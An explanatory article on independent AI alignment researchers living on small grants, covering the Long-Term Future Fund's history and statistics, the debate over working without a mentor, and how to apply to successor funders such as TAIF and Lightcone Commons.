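# Independent alignment researchers on small grants, working without supervision

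## Who independent alignment researchers are and how grants came to pay them

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people checking them. Some researchers use argument and mathematics (conceptual research), and others run experiments on existing models (empirical research).

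Most alignment researchers work for an employer or at a university, but independent ones are self-employed and no one directs their work. A few live on savings, but many live on a small grant, which in this field means a one-off payment of between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand dollars from a charitable fund. The stipend is the part that pays for rent and food, and the rest may go on computing, equipment or travel. In 2021, for instance, Adam Shimi got $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research while moving into the field from theoretical computer science, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021).

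An upskilling grant pays for months of study and practice and does not require research results. The amounts vary widely. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists grants from the same fund that include $745 for one person to take part in a study programme on machine-learning safety and $110,000 for another to spend a year preparing for a job in the field.

### What a supervisor or an employer supplies

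Supervision here means regular direction and criticism from a more experienced researcher whose job it is to give it. People who have it tend not to notice how many separate things come with it:

- **A problem.** A doctoral supervisor or team lead usually hands a newcomer a question that someone has already judged worth asking and small enough to finish.
- **Criticism**, from a person who reads the draft because they have to, and who knows the field well enough to find the mistake.
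- **Deadlines**, such as a weekly meeting or a conference submission.
- **Colleagues**, who answer small questions and notice when somebody stops turning up.
- **A reference**, so that the next employer or funder can trust work they have no time to assess.
- **A judgement of progress**, meaning someone else's view on whether the work is going anywhere, with the power to change its course or stop it.

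Bergal and colleagues, who managed the fund's grants, wrote that their grantees lacked benefits of a salaried job such as health insurance, office space and operations support. They acknowledged that a stipend often gives less financial security than full-time employment.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, explained why they had paid for part of one student's master's degree at Stanford. They thought that a master's student runs lower personal risks than an independent researcher, because a university offers more social support and more safeguards for mental health. They also worried that he might get less mentorship relevant to alignment than people coming out of a dedicated training programme. They had read a great many applications, but they gave no data for these opinions.

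The line between supervised and unsupervised work is blurred. One 2023 grantee had a six-month stipend for a project supervised by Neel Nanda, an established researcher in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model). Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, got half her stipend from the fund and half from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment since long before the subject became popular. Grant records usually give the length and topic of the work, but it is much harder to tell from them whether anybody read the drafts.

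### The Long-Term Future Fund turns to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made many of the small grants in this field. It opened in 2017 as one of the EA Funds, a set of donor-supported funds connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The LTFF covered work on humanity's long-run future, so it also funded projects on pandemics, nuclear war, forecasting and community building. A small team of managers, most of whom had other jobs, read the applications and recommended grants, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund, had to approve.

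The Long-Term Future Fund's round before spring 2019 included money for Ought, a nonprofit trying out alignment ideas in real applications, and for a one-off AI safety event. After applications for the next round had closed, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived, and the managers reopened the form for two weeks. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150. Three organisations shared $250,000, and the other 18 grants went to named people, though several of these people were running projects (a forecasting platform, a biosecurity summit, a community hub) and only a handful were doing alignment research of their own.

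Three of that handful got $30,000 each for what the fund manager Alex Zhu called independent deconfusion research, which tries to make a vague idea about AI precise enough to reason with. He gave nearly the same reasons for each grant: the directions looked promising, and he learned a lot whenever he talked with the person. He had co-founded a company with one of them. The fund therefore picked these people largely on conversation and acquaintance. Researchers at MIRI, which neither employed nor directed them, were to assess the quality of the results.

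Alex Turner, then a third-year doctoral student, got another $30,000 to free his time from teaching. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, liked how Turner worked: he had read through many mathematics textbooks in public, asked for criticism early and started on open problems before he felt fully prepared. Habryka was much less keen on the research itself, which was about measuring how much an AI agent changes its surroundings, and thought it very unlikely to make concrete progress on the core problems. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted were excited, and said he probably would not have done so otherwise, at least at that size.

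The round also included a $10,000 upskilling grant for Orpheus Lummis to study before starting a doctorate in machine learning. Habryka argued that people who take the ordinary academic route can go straight into making AI more capable, and that paid time to think beforehand makes this less likely. He said he felt least confident about this grant, and was somewhat reassured that it was the smallest of the round.

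By November 2019 the pattern had settled. Oliver Habryka (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, listed 15 grants worth $471,000, of which four were for people doing or moving into alignment research:

- $30,000 for John Wentworth, who wanted a theory of abstraction, roughly of how an agent can reason about a world much bigger than itself;
- $30,000 for Daniel Demski, for independent work on the mathematical foundations of agents;
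- $43,000 for Vojtěch Kovařík, a mathematician and game theorist, to spend a year visiting research groups;
- $10,000 for Joe Collman, for a solo project with guidance from the academic David Krueger.

The evidence for these was mostly testimonials. Wentworth had also been posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, a public site for alignment research, where several leading researchers had engaged with them.

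In 2019 the case for paying individuals rested on an argument about gaps in funding. In the comments on that list, a reader pointed out that hardly any of the recipients were large organisations and asked who was supposed to fund the medium-sized ones. Habryka answered that small projects were the underfunded ones, since bigger funders such as Open Philanthropy concentrated on grants to larger organisations. He pictured the LTFF funding a project until it had enough to show that a large funder could evaluate it easily. The reader was not fully persuaded, and said that about half of the seven or so organisations they knew well were frustrated with the funding they could get. An outside evaluator later reviewed the 2018 and 2019 grants.

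### Growth, and what the money went on

In 2021 the fund dropped its rounds and began taking applications at any time (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Bergal and colleagues counted about 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million.

In 2021 and 2022 a beginner had few openings in alignment, and many of those were informal arrangements that began with a cold email. The SERI MATS programme (now MATS), which the LTFF helped to fund, began matching beginners with established researchers for eight weeks at a time. Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, noted in 2023 that the programme offered fewer natural routes into a job with a manager than an internship at an organisation did. Many who finished the programme went on to receive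 LTFF grants for independent projects.

In late 2022, around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a large source of funding disappeared, the managers raised their bar for grants. By mid-2023 they had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that still met it. The bar peaked around September 2023, and by early 2024 it had returned to about its level of a year earlier.

Over its lifetime, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. The average was about $43,000, but grant sizes varied widely. Zhang and colleagues listed $500 for a student's laptop, and in 2022 the fund gave more than $400,000 to an AI governance research group.

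The fund seems never to have published how much of this money paid for independent alignment research. In the comments on the forum copy of the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* (2023), a reader asked for a breakdown by cause area and was told that no good one existed. The count below is a rough one based on the one-line grant descriptions. It includes people paid to do their own technical alignment work, alone or in small teams, and people paid to study for it. It excludes doctoral funding, equipment, travel, governance, biosecurity, events and organisations.

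| Period | Source of the list | Public entries | Own alignment research | Upskilling or transition | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | 21 | 4 | 1 | 24% |
| November 2019 | Habryka | 15 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | Bergal and colleagues | about 260 | about 75 | about 35 | about 40% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | about 107 | about 45 | about 13 | a little over half |

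Someone else sorting the same lines would get somewhat different numbers, because "Support to work on AI safety" could mean almost anything, some recipients were students working between terms, and 52 grantees in the 2022–2023 period asked for no public report. But only a very different reading would move the share for 2022 onwards down to a quarter or up to three quarters. The share is lower by dollars, since organisations get larger grants. From 2022 to April 2023, research entries came to around $3.5 million and upskilling entries to around $0.8 million, together about a third of the $13.0 million the managers recommended.

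If the share stayed near 40% over the fund's whole life, the fund made perhaps 300 to 350 grants of this kind. The number of people is smaller because some received several grants. Wentworth received $30,000 in 2019, $180,000 in 2022 and $200,000 in 2024, and Turner received at least five grants.

### How many people work this way

No published count from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate independent alignment researchers from everyone else. This is almost inevitable, because people usually count the field by listing organisations, looking up or guessing the staff of each, and adding the numbers. One such count in 2025 came to roughly 600 full-time technical AI safety workers at about 70 organisations. It listed a couple of well-known individuals separately but would have missed a person on a six-month stipend.

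The compiler of an earlier count, from 2022, did try to include such people by going by hand through everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about six months and removing those who worked at an organisation already on the list. That left about 80 people out of roughly 300 technical researchers, and the compiler gave a range of 15 to 150 for the 80. The figure includes master's and doctoral students and members of training programmes as well as the self-employed, but leaves out independents who did not post on the forum.

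The grant lists allow another kind of estimate. The LTFF made about 58 research and upskilling grants in the eleven months to March 2024. If the average grant covered six months, a common length in the descriptions, the LTFF was supporting about 30 people at any one time. The total number of independent researchers was higher, because other funders also paid individuals and some people funded themselves. Not all of them worked without supervision, since about a dozen of the 58 grants went to people continuing or extending MATS projects, often with the same mentor. Both methods are consistent with a total between several dozen and the low hundreds, and I would not trust a narrower range. It is unclear whether the number has grown since 2024, because both the field and the number of organisations that can hire have grown.

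### The fund closes

In August 2026, EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the LTFF's managers were stepping back and closing the fund. The outgoing lead gave his own account of the reasons and warned that his colleagues might disagree with parts of it.

One reason was that other funders had partly filled the gap. Few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several ran high-volume programmes, including for people changing careers. Another was that the managers had limited time. The LTFF had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their week doing research or running organisations, on the theory that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work and seldom form deep views of their own about it. But these managers always had other work to do, and by 2026 several of them thought it mattered more than grantmaking.

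Some of the grants that most excited the lead were also legally unusual, which took up a disproportionate amount of time and created risk for CEA. His examples included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy advocacy. Over time he found himself ruling out grants because of what CEA could comfortably handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it.

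This trouble had existed since the grants began. In the spring 2019 round, CEA turned down a recommended $20,000 grant because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and a private donor eventually paid instead. A charity that funds another charity can rely partly on the recipient's legal status, but one that pays a person must itself show that the payment serves a charitable purpose. By 2023 the fund's lawyers were asking for appendices to its public reports explaining how it set stipends, who was eligible, and why paying someone to study fell within its charitable aims.

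Still, it is hard to say how much grants to individuals contributed to the closure. The lead also wrote that most of what the LTFF funded was well within what CEA could do, and by 2023 close to half of what it funded went to people working or studying on their own. The unusual cases may have been a small part of that half.

About $3.7 million was left. A quarter goes to start the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), a successor at EA Funds with a new full-time team. The rest goes to projects like those the LTFF used to support, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share costs. TAIF accepts applications from individuals, and EA Funds says it and CEA are trying to make such grants easier to process.

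## Deciding whether to work without a supervisor

John Wentworth, whom the LTFF first funded in 2019, made the fullest argument for working alone in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He was 29, set his own research agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. A grant application took him about a day, and an answer usually came in about a month. He published most of his work on the Alignment Forum and its parent site, LessWrong, and had almost no academic administration to deal with.

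Wentworth also thought alignment suited independent work. Alignment researchers lack answers and disagree about how to pose the questions. He compared this with optics before Newton, when, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to build the subject up from its foundations because there were no standard methods. Wentworth doubted that the existing approaches to alignment would be enough, and thought new ones needed people who were not committed to senior researchers' strategies. If he is right, a supervisor may know no better than a newcomer which direction to take.

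Researchers working on the hardest problems may have no supervisor available. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* warns that the most important problems tend to be hard for outsiders to understand, and so attract less funding and mentorship.

But a supervisor who is wrong about the future of the field might still know that somebody tried a student's idea years ago, and why it failed. Wentworth himself quoted Adam Shimi's remark that most people who try to go where no one has gone take the most obvious direction, where everyone has already been. Wentworth's remedy was to use knowledge that others in the field lack, as he had done with systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He told people whose tools were programming and some machine learning to write up their ideas anyway, but not to be surprised if someone had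 got there first.

He asked a lot of his readers:

- They need broad technical knowledge, probably at graduate level, though not a doctorate. He never went to graduate school himself, but said that his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a doctoral programme.
- They need their own view of what stands in the way of alignment and how their work would help. He recommended two questions in the spirit of the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were and whether they were working on them. Having no answer was, he thought, probably the most common mistake of people entering the field.
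- They have to read a lot of other people's half-formal writing, and explain their own intuitions to readers who don't share them.
- They should be glad to have nobody telling them what to do.

Some people have started more modestly. In the comments under Wentworth's guide, Steven Byrnes described taking up alignment as a hobby in 2019, while he had a full-time job and children, hoping eventually to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas were bad. He blogged about different ones for about a year and then applied to the LTFF, which rejected him with advice on what was missing. A few months later, another funder who had seen the rejected application offered him a grant. He kept his job until then, so he never had a gap in income.

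Wentworth was describing a path that had worked for him. By his account, the LTFF was complaining that year of having too few good projects to fund, but within about a year it had raised its bar. The most useful evidence would be what one reader asked for, a review by someone who had started out by following the guide.

### The fund managers' doubts

The LTFF's managers disagreed about independent work. In a public Q&A in late 2020, someone asked how the fund planned to sustain independent researchers, since it seemed to make few repeat grants. Adam Gleave, one of the managers, replied that he tended to think it was hard for people to do great work independently. He was open to funding it, but wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for the applicant. He said other managers worried more about bad incentives inside established institutions, especially universities,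 and were more willing to fund people outside them.

A reader objected that every entry-level job in AI safety was very competitive, so failing to get one was weak evidence that a person could not have done it well. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed. He often saw extremely talented people fail to get into AI doctoral programmes that he was sure would have taken them a few years earlier.

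Gleave liked grants as a way into a job. Employers avoid risky hires because firing people damages morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A funder can take the risk instead by paying someone for a while so they can produce work to show employers. But Gleave objected to having a large fraction of people work alone for the long term, because he saw huge advantages in the structure and mentorship an organisation can provide. If organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster. He said he might change his mind if flourishing communities formed among independent researchers, but at the time he thought their position was much worse than a job, particularly for anyone who might want a conventional career later.

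In a separate exchange, another of the fund's managers called independent research a trap that could waste certain people's talent and leave them with bad experiences. A critic answered that graduate school had the same faults and lasted five to ten times longer. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, but did not accept that the risk grew in proportion to the time, since many students who are a poor fit leave early. The critic then suggested telling grantees plainly that they could stop at any point and return the unspent money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times, but was not sure.

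### Founders who had no mentors

The reader who had objected to Gleave also argued that people had already succeeded without mentors. The founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors, the reader said, and independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. The reader saw an organisation as a collaboration between formerly independent researchers that had become permanent.

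This shows that people can start without a mentor in the field. Candidates can learn little from it about their own chances, because it counts only the people whose efforts turned into organisations. Suppose that ten founders started this way. The list of founders would be the same whether 20 people had tried or 500, but the success rate would be 50% in the first case and 2% in the second. Nobody in the exchange gave a figure for how many had tried.

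The comparison has other weaknesses. Some founders who had no mentor in AI safety may have learned to do research under a supervisor in another subject. They also had few alternatives, whereas a beginner today can apply to mentored programmes. And if organisations grew out of collaborations, their founders already had colleagues when they started them, which supports finding colleagues more than working alone.

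### What a mentor is worth

Gleave, who went on to found the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI, later made his case more fully with Ortega and McGowan in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. They considered people who want to become research leads, meaning people who think up research ideas, choose between them and decide what to do about the results. Testing an idea by experiment can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often see straight away how promising it is. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets feedback every week, along with the reasons for it, while someone working alone gets feedback perhaps twice a year.

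How much a mentor matters depends on the field. In interpretability, where an experiment may take an afternoon, Gleave and colleagues thought lacking one might be only a modest disadvantage. They expected the disadvantage to be much larger where projects take a long time or experiments cannot show that an idea is wrong.

Wentworth's argument is strongest for conceptual research. A mentor's opinion is most needed there, because little else will correct a mistake, but it is also least reliable, because senior researchers disagree so much. Two people with opposite views of the field can still agree that a proof has a gap, which suggests that someone doing conceptual research can more safely go without direction than without criticism. Wentworth seems to see some value in supervision for beginners, since he went on to supervise many scholars in the MATS programme.

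Gleave and colleagues thought most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months were unlikely to be enough. They also wrote that mentoring during a doctorate varies a lot between advisers, that students often have poor mental health, and that a doctorate does very little to teach anyone whether a result matters for safety. They acknowledged that their advice looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years, since it takes about that long to become a research lead. One commenter on the Wentworth guide, in the seventh year of a doctorate, was writing a thesis that was highly unlikely to be any use for alignment.

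The comparison therefore has to be with a particular offer. The careers charity 80,000 Hours pointed out that a doctoral student's learning and quality of life depend on the supervisor, and that it can be very hard to tell in advance whether a supervisor is a good choice. It also said that empirical researchers learn best by working somewhere that does both high-quality engineering and cutting-edge research.

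That helps only those who can get in. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Some advice on independent research* (2022), described the difficulty as an apparent paradox. Anyone who can come up with a good research agenda is someone that organisations want to hire, and anyone who cannot is unlikely to do good research alone. He had been doing independent research beside his doctorate for about a year, and thought there were still several situations in which it made sense:

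- as a side project or a move between fields, for people who already have research experience;
- when no existing group is working on the person's agenda;
- when there are too few jobs to go round;
- when the person does not want full-time work, or wants to live somewhere without a suitable employer.

Many people who came to him for advice realised, as they talked, that they wanted to understand and replicate existing work more than to produce something new. Since they mainly wanted to learn, he recommended that they work through a published curriculum, alone or with others. He also worried that independent research was becoming the standard answer whenever organisations had no room for more people.

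### What people have advised since 2025

Recent advice to beginners mostly discourages starting alone. Neel Nanda, who has mentored many newcomers, considers interpretability unusually easy to learn without a teacher, because there is plenty of teaching material, it needs little computing power and experiments give quick results. Yet in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) he told readers to make finding a mentor a major priority. When he began supervising, he was very surprised at how much difference a weekly check-in could make. He reported that people new to the subject often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months with him in MATS. He picks them from many applicants, so some might have done well anyway.

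A facilitator on a technical course run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety online, told beginners not to try writing a first paper alone. Most papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, had four or more authors. The facilitator assumed a typical team of four, with three people working 15 to 20 hours a week for about four months and a senior researcher giving two to five, and estimated that this equals about six months of full-time work for one person. Those hours add up to roughly 800 to 1,100, or five to six and a half months, which is consistent with the estimate. A solo author would also need the skills that a team divides among its members. The facilitator suggested applying instead to SPAR, a part-time online programme that accepted about 20% of people who applied to between three and five of its projects, but still recommended solo projects of up to a week or two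 for learning.

People who have worked independently give similar warnings. The first piece of advice to a past self in *My AI Safety Independent Research Engineer Path So Far* is to find a structured programme, and the second is to start with one- or two-month projects that senior researchers have approved.

*The Leaky AI Safety Pipeline* (2026) is more encouraging. It was written by an independent researcher who, with one other independent collaborator, got a first AI security paper into a conference workshop after eight months of work. The researcher disputed a belief common among their friends that a fellowship is the only way into the field, and noted that there are too few mentors for everyone. But the researcher found working entirely alone hugely detrimental, and said that a long conversation with an AI model could reinforce a flawed premise. They estimated that explaining one's thinking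 to a committed collaborator provides about 80% of the correction a mentor would.

That figure is a guess from one person's experience, and a collaborator who is also new to the field will miss some of the same mistakes. The figure still makes the choice less stark, because collaborators are far easier to find than supervisors, as Nanda also said. About a dozen of the researcher's friends had taken a BlueDot course. Very few of them later published peer-reviewed technical work, and those who gave up on research blamed a lack of mentorship. People who give up have a reason to blame something outside themselves, but this complaint matches what the mentors report.

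### Trying it for two months

People can try independent research for a short period before committing to a year of it. In 2023 the LTFF paid one person for two months to find out whether they would like life as an independent alignment researcher, whether they were any good at it, which areas looked most promising and whether they could contribute anything.

The grantee looked for an open problem in each subfield, worked on it for a week or two, and tracked how hopeful they felt and how much progress they seemed to be making. At that pace, two months is enough time for four to eight problems. The grantee spent the first month at home and the second in a shared office.

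The result was mostly positive. The grantee found it easier than expected to start contributing, and often made what felt like significant progress within a few weeks. Writing code and running experiments took less time than they had thought, while deciding what to do next and writing up took much longer. They loved the freedom but found it hard to decide when to drop a direction, felt guilty about days off and sometimes worried about wasting the donors' money. After one month they knew they wanted to carry on and applied to another funder, which turned them down. They signed up to deliver food to pay the rent while waiting to hear about other grants.

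Choosing and abandoning several problems in two months, with nobody to ask, seems a good way for someone to test whether they can stand working without a supervisor. Changing subfields during that time also makes them less likely to mistake dislike of one topic for dislike of research.

This kind of trial is a much weaker test of ability, because the grantee was measuring their own hope and progress, and a beginner can feel both while making an elementary mistake. Even a brief outside opinion at the end of each stint would have made the record more useful. Short stints also favour empirical work, since anyone might make no progress on a conceptual problem in two weeks. Two months is too short to show how a person copes when a project gets stuck. Hobbhahn guessed that a typical solo project goes well at first, then runs into obstacles that are larger than they looked, and shrinks until the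 grant runs out. *The Leaky AI Safety Pipeline* reports that its writer's habit of switching projects whenever things got difficult had kept them from contributing anything substantive in the past, and a short trial would not expose that habit.

A commenter with three years of savings asked Wentworth how many weeks of work would make a funder unlikely to reject them wrongly, and suggested eight. Wentworth thought eight weeks was a little short for doing anything at all, because newcomers need time to get going, and proposed 12 to 16. He added that writing up the process mattered more than writing up the results.

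People can try quicker tests first. Nanda said many newcomers spend a weekend on a small project when they apply to work with him, and he expected this to tell them more about whether they want to do the work than a lot of reading would. Another independent researcher, commenting on Wentworth's guide, suggested skimming several research agendas and judging which looked most promising and which one could contribute to. Someone who sees no difference between them is probably not suited to working alone. This test takes an afternoon, but it shows only that a person has opinions, not that they are good.

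### Questions to answer first

Gleave and colleagues gave four questions for anyone considering independent research, covering their skills, track record, past experience of working with little accountability, and sources of mentorship. The table includes these and others that follow from the arguments above. Nobody seems to have checked whether the answers predict how well people do at independent research.

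| Question | Answers that speak against working alone |
|---|---|
| Is the aim to produce a result or to learn? | To learn, when a programme or job that teaches the same things is open |
| Who will criticise the work, and how often? | Nobody has agreed to, or someone will glance at a draft every few months |
| How long before a wrong idea shows itself? | Months, with no critic in the meantime |
| Does the candidate have most of the skills the project needs, and some finished research? | Neither |
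| How did earlier long stretches without deadlines go? | Badly, or there have not been any |
| What are the main obstacles to alignment, and how would this project help? | No answer, or one that the candidate cannot defend |
| What else is on offer? | A good supervisor or team working on something close enough |
| What happens if the next funder says no? | The rent goes unpaid |

A candidate can fix some of these problems before starting. Someone with no critic can look for a collaborator, and someone with no savings can keep their job and begin in the evenings, as Byrnes did, if the job leaves them enough energy. Someone who has never worked without deadlines can try it for a couple of months. A record of long, unstructured projects that failed is harder to change, and someone with that record should probably accept an offer of decent supervision, even if the topic is their second choice.

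## Applying for a grant and budgeting for it

Since the LTFF closed, someone who wants a grant to do alignment research alone has had two main places to apply, TAIF (the LTFF's successor) and Lightcone Commons. Both accept individuals without a university or employer, but they differ in how much money they have, how fast they answer and whom an applicant has to convince.

### Where an individual can apply

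TAIF takes applications all year. Its grants usually run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It funds training for researchers, so an upskilling grant is possible in principle. But when EA Funds launched TAIF, it focused mostly on founders, arguing that the field had many fellowships, courses and upskilling grants but much less support for starting organisations. Someone asking for six months to study may have a harder time than someone whose project could grow into an organisation, though this is a guess from the fund's stated aims.

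TAIF began with about $1 million, apparently most of it from the LTFF's parting grant, and is trying to raise more. That would fund about 23 grants at the LTFF's lifetime average of about $43,000. EA Funds declined to promise a reply time until it could meet one, and warned that replies would be slower in the first few months. It also promised a quarterly report before the end of 2026 but doesn't seem to have published one by mid-November, so applicants have no acceptance rate or typical wait to plan around.

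Lightcone Commons has far more money and a more complicated process, which Lightcone Commons describes roughly as follows:

1. The applicant explains what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and the practical details. They can keep editing the document after submitting it.
2. Staff read it and add star ratings from one to five, topic tags and a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote the text.
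3. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund in order of priority. They earn 2% of whatever money funders give on their advice.
4. Each funder ranks projects directly, chooses evaluators to follow, or does both.
5. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

Suppose one funder is giving away $2 million and another $1 million, and both think a researcher should get $60,000. The larger funder pays $40,000 and the smaller one $20,000. If the smaller funder thinks the researcher should get $90,000, it pays the extra $30,000 alone.

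Nobody can veto a grant, so one evaluator whom funders trust can get an odd project funded even if the others dislike it. That should suit independent researchers whose ideas divide senior people. But evaluators can skip any application, and an applicant none of them knows may get very little attention. Staff ratings could then matter a lot. A reader of the announcement asked Habryka, who runs the platform, whether the staff's criteria would end up steering the money, which seems a fair concern.

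Habryka expected funders to give out $15 million to $25 million in the first round, and hoped for similar amounts every three months. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, made the largest pledge, $10 million, on condition that others put in another $10 million. Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was to give about $5 million more. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided on the grants and published a report on them. Independent researchers can check that report to see how many people like them got money. Those who applied after the deadline can expect an answer around 23 January 2027.

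Several of the terms matter more to individuals than to organisations:

- **Charitable status.** Lightcone Commons decides whether a person's work counts as charitable. If it does, the platform arranges fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives the money and takes legal responsibility for it. Some funders can pay only for charitable work, so a project that fails this test has fewer possible funders.
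- **Country.** According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, grants to people in Russia or India are very unlikely, because it is nearly impossible to send money there. A reader in India suggested a research contract instead, since payments for services fall outside the Indian law on foreign donations. Habryka said he would look into it, but the restriction was still there in mid-November.
- **Privacy.** Funders and evaluators can show an application to outside references and can tell the public that the person applied. Anyone whose current employer does not know about their plans should think about this first.
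- **Several applications.** A person can send more than one, but must be able to carry out all of them at once, because different funders might each choose a different one.

People can also apply through the Epistemics Fund, which Ought sponsors. Those applications enter the standard round as well, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

It is less clear whether individuals can apply to the Alignment Project, a £27 million programme that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with companies, charities and other governments. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, but does not say whether someone without an institution could apply. The three projects it describes in detail came from a nonprofit and from professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. A second round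 was due to open in summer 2026, and an independent researcher should ask about eligibility before spending a week on a proposal.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, offers grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and applicants can ask for any combination of these. Its call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, is for researchers and builders, which probably includes individuals. Foresight gives priority to people who want to be active at a hub in person. The latest deadline was 31 October 2026.

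### What reviewers look for

Reviewers have little time for each application. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks reviewers for about 30 hours. With more than 200 applications, that allowed about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz regularly spends more than 30 hours and still felt short of time. As an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, he planned to ignore most projects outside the areas he knows. An applicant should therefore name the research problem in the first few lines and then say what they have already done on it.

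The best public evidence on the standard for funding is the Long-Term Future Fund's list of grant applications it narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. The fund changed details to hide applicants' identities and did not mark which projects it funded. The table shows seven of the nine projects, with monthly costs calculated from the fund's figures.

| Project | Amount | Months of work | Cost per person per month |
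|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research on deception in language models | $60,000 | 6 | $10,000 |
| Security standards for DNA synthesis | $105,000 | 10 | $10,500 |
| Benchmark for goal-directed behaviour, by three people | $65,000 | 9 in total | $7,200 |
| Finishing a book on international AI governance | $25,000 | 4 | $6,250 |
| Study of coalitions in AI governance, with mentors | $40,000 | 8 | $5,000 |
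| Doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave | $175,000 | 36 | $4,900 |
| Replacing parts of neural networks with readable programs | $6,000 | Weekends only | Not comparable |

The independent researcher in the first row had published in major machine-learning venues and helped a volunteer programme grow from 20 people to more than 150, but was still a borderline case. None of the nine projects was an upskilling grant, so the list is little help in judging what beginners need. The fund did seriously consider small part-time requests. The person in the last row had a full-time job in industry and wanted money only for weekend work, which is a much safer way to start than resigning.

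The LTFF's eligibility rules, which Bergal and colleagues published in 2023, required applicants to show that they had the skills for the work or study they planned, through past experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". People asking for career support also had to show a strong interest in a relevant field. An application that demonstrated familiarity with the field could count as evidence of that interest, so a beginner with no record could partly make up for it by writing well about existing research.

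Reviewers often back a person whose ideas they doubt. In 2023, Habryka recommended $220,000 to pay Alex Turner for a year, although he still had the doubts about Turner's research that he had in 2019. He thought Turner did good work within the directions he chose and had produced more insight than expected. Habryka also thought it was more important to reward work that showed Habryka had been partly wrong than work whose effects he was already sure of.

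Habryka had another problem evaluating Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematics was so dense that he could not find anyone to explain it simply. He relied on references and on her comments in other people's online discussions. Both cases suggest that conceptual researchers should give reviewers something they can judge without following the whole argument, such as a criticism that changed someone's mind or the name of a person who has checked a proof. Both researchers had long records, though, and Habryka might well have turned down a newcomer with the same ideas.

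Cost counts against an application more directly than many applicants may realise. One LTFF manager guessed that the team explicitly calculated cost-effectiveness for only 5% to 20% of grants, but another usually compared each request with a typical grant that was only just worth making. If a request cost three times as much, the manager asked whether three such grants would do more good. Under that method, a $120,000 request competes with three $40,000 requests, so a cheaper version of the same project is easier to justify.

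The bar for funding also changes with the money available. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the higher bar from the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund made earlier that year.

### The chance of getting a grant

From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections (applications that managers turned down without a full review). The two rates imply that about a quarter of applications were desk-rejected. The median response time was 29 days, and the average grant was about $37,000.

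Even 37.4% may overstate an applicant's chance of being funded. The fund's monthly averages imply almost 1,200 applications over those sixteen months, and it paid out 327 grants, about 27% of that number. Applications that were still open, withdrawn, or approved but not yet funded probably explain much of the difference. The published rate covers only applications the fund had decided on, so it leaves out people who gave up waiting.

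Other programmes accept a far smaller share of applications. The UK's Alignment Project funded 60 of at least 800, or at most 7.5%. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grant programme funded 42 of 654, or 6.4%. These figures do not show that the blog's judges were stricter than the LTFF's managers, because the mix of applicants differed. The blog's organisers also said they rejected many great ideas for reasons such as conflicts of interest, too little money or too little time to evaluate them properly.

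Suppose someone applies to three funders and has a 37.4% chance with each. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that all three refuse is 0.626 × 0.626 × 0.626, or about 24.5%. The chance of at least one grant is then about 75%.

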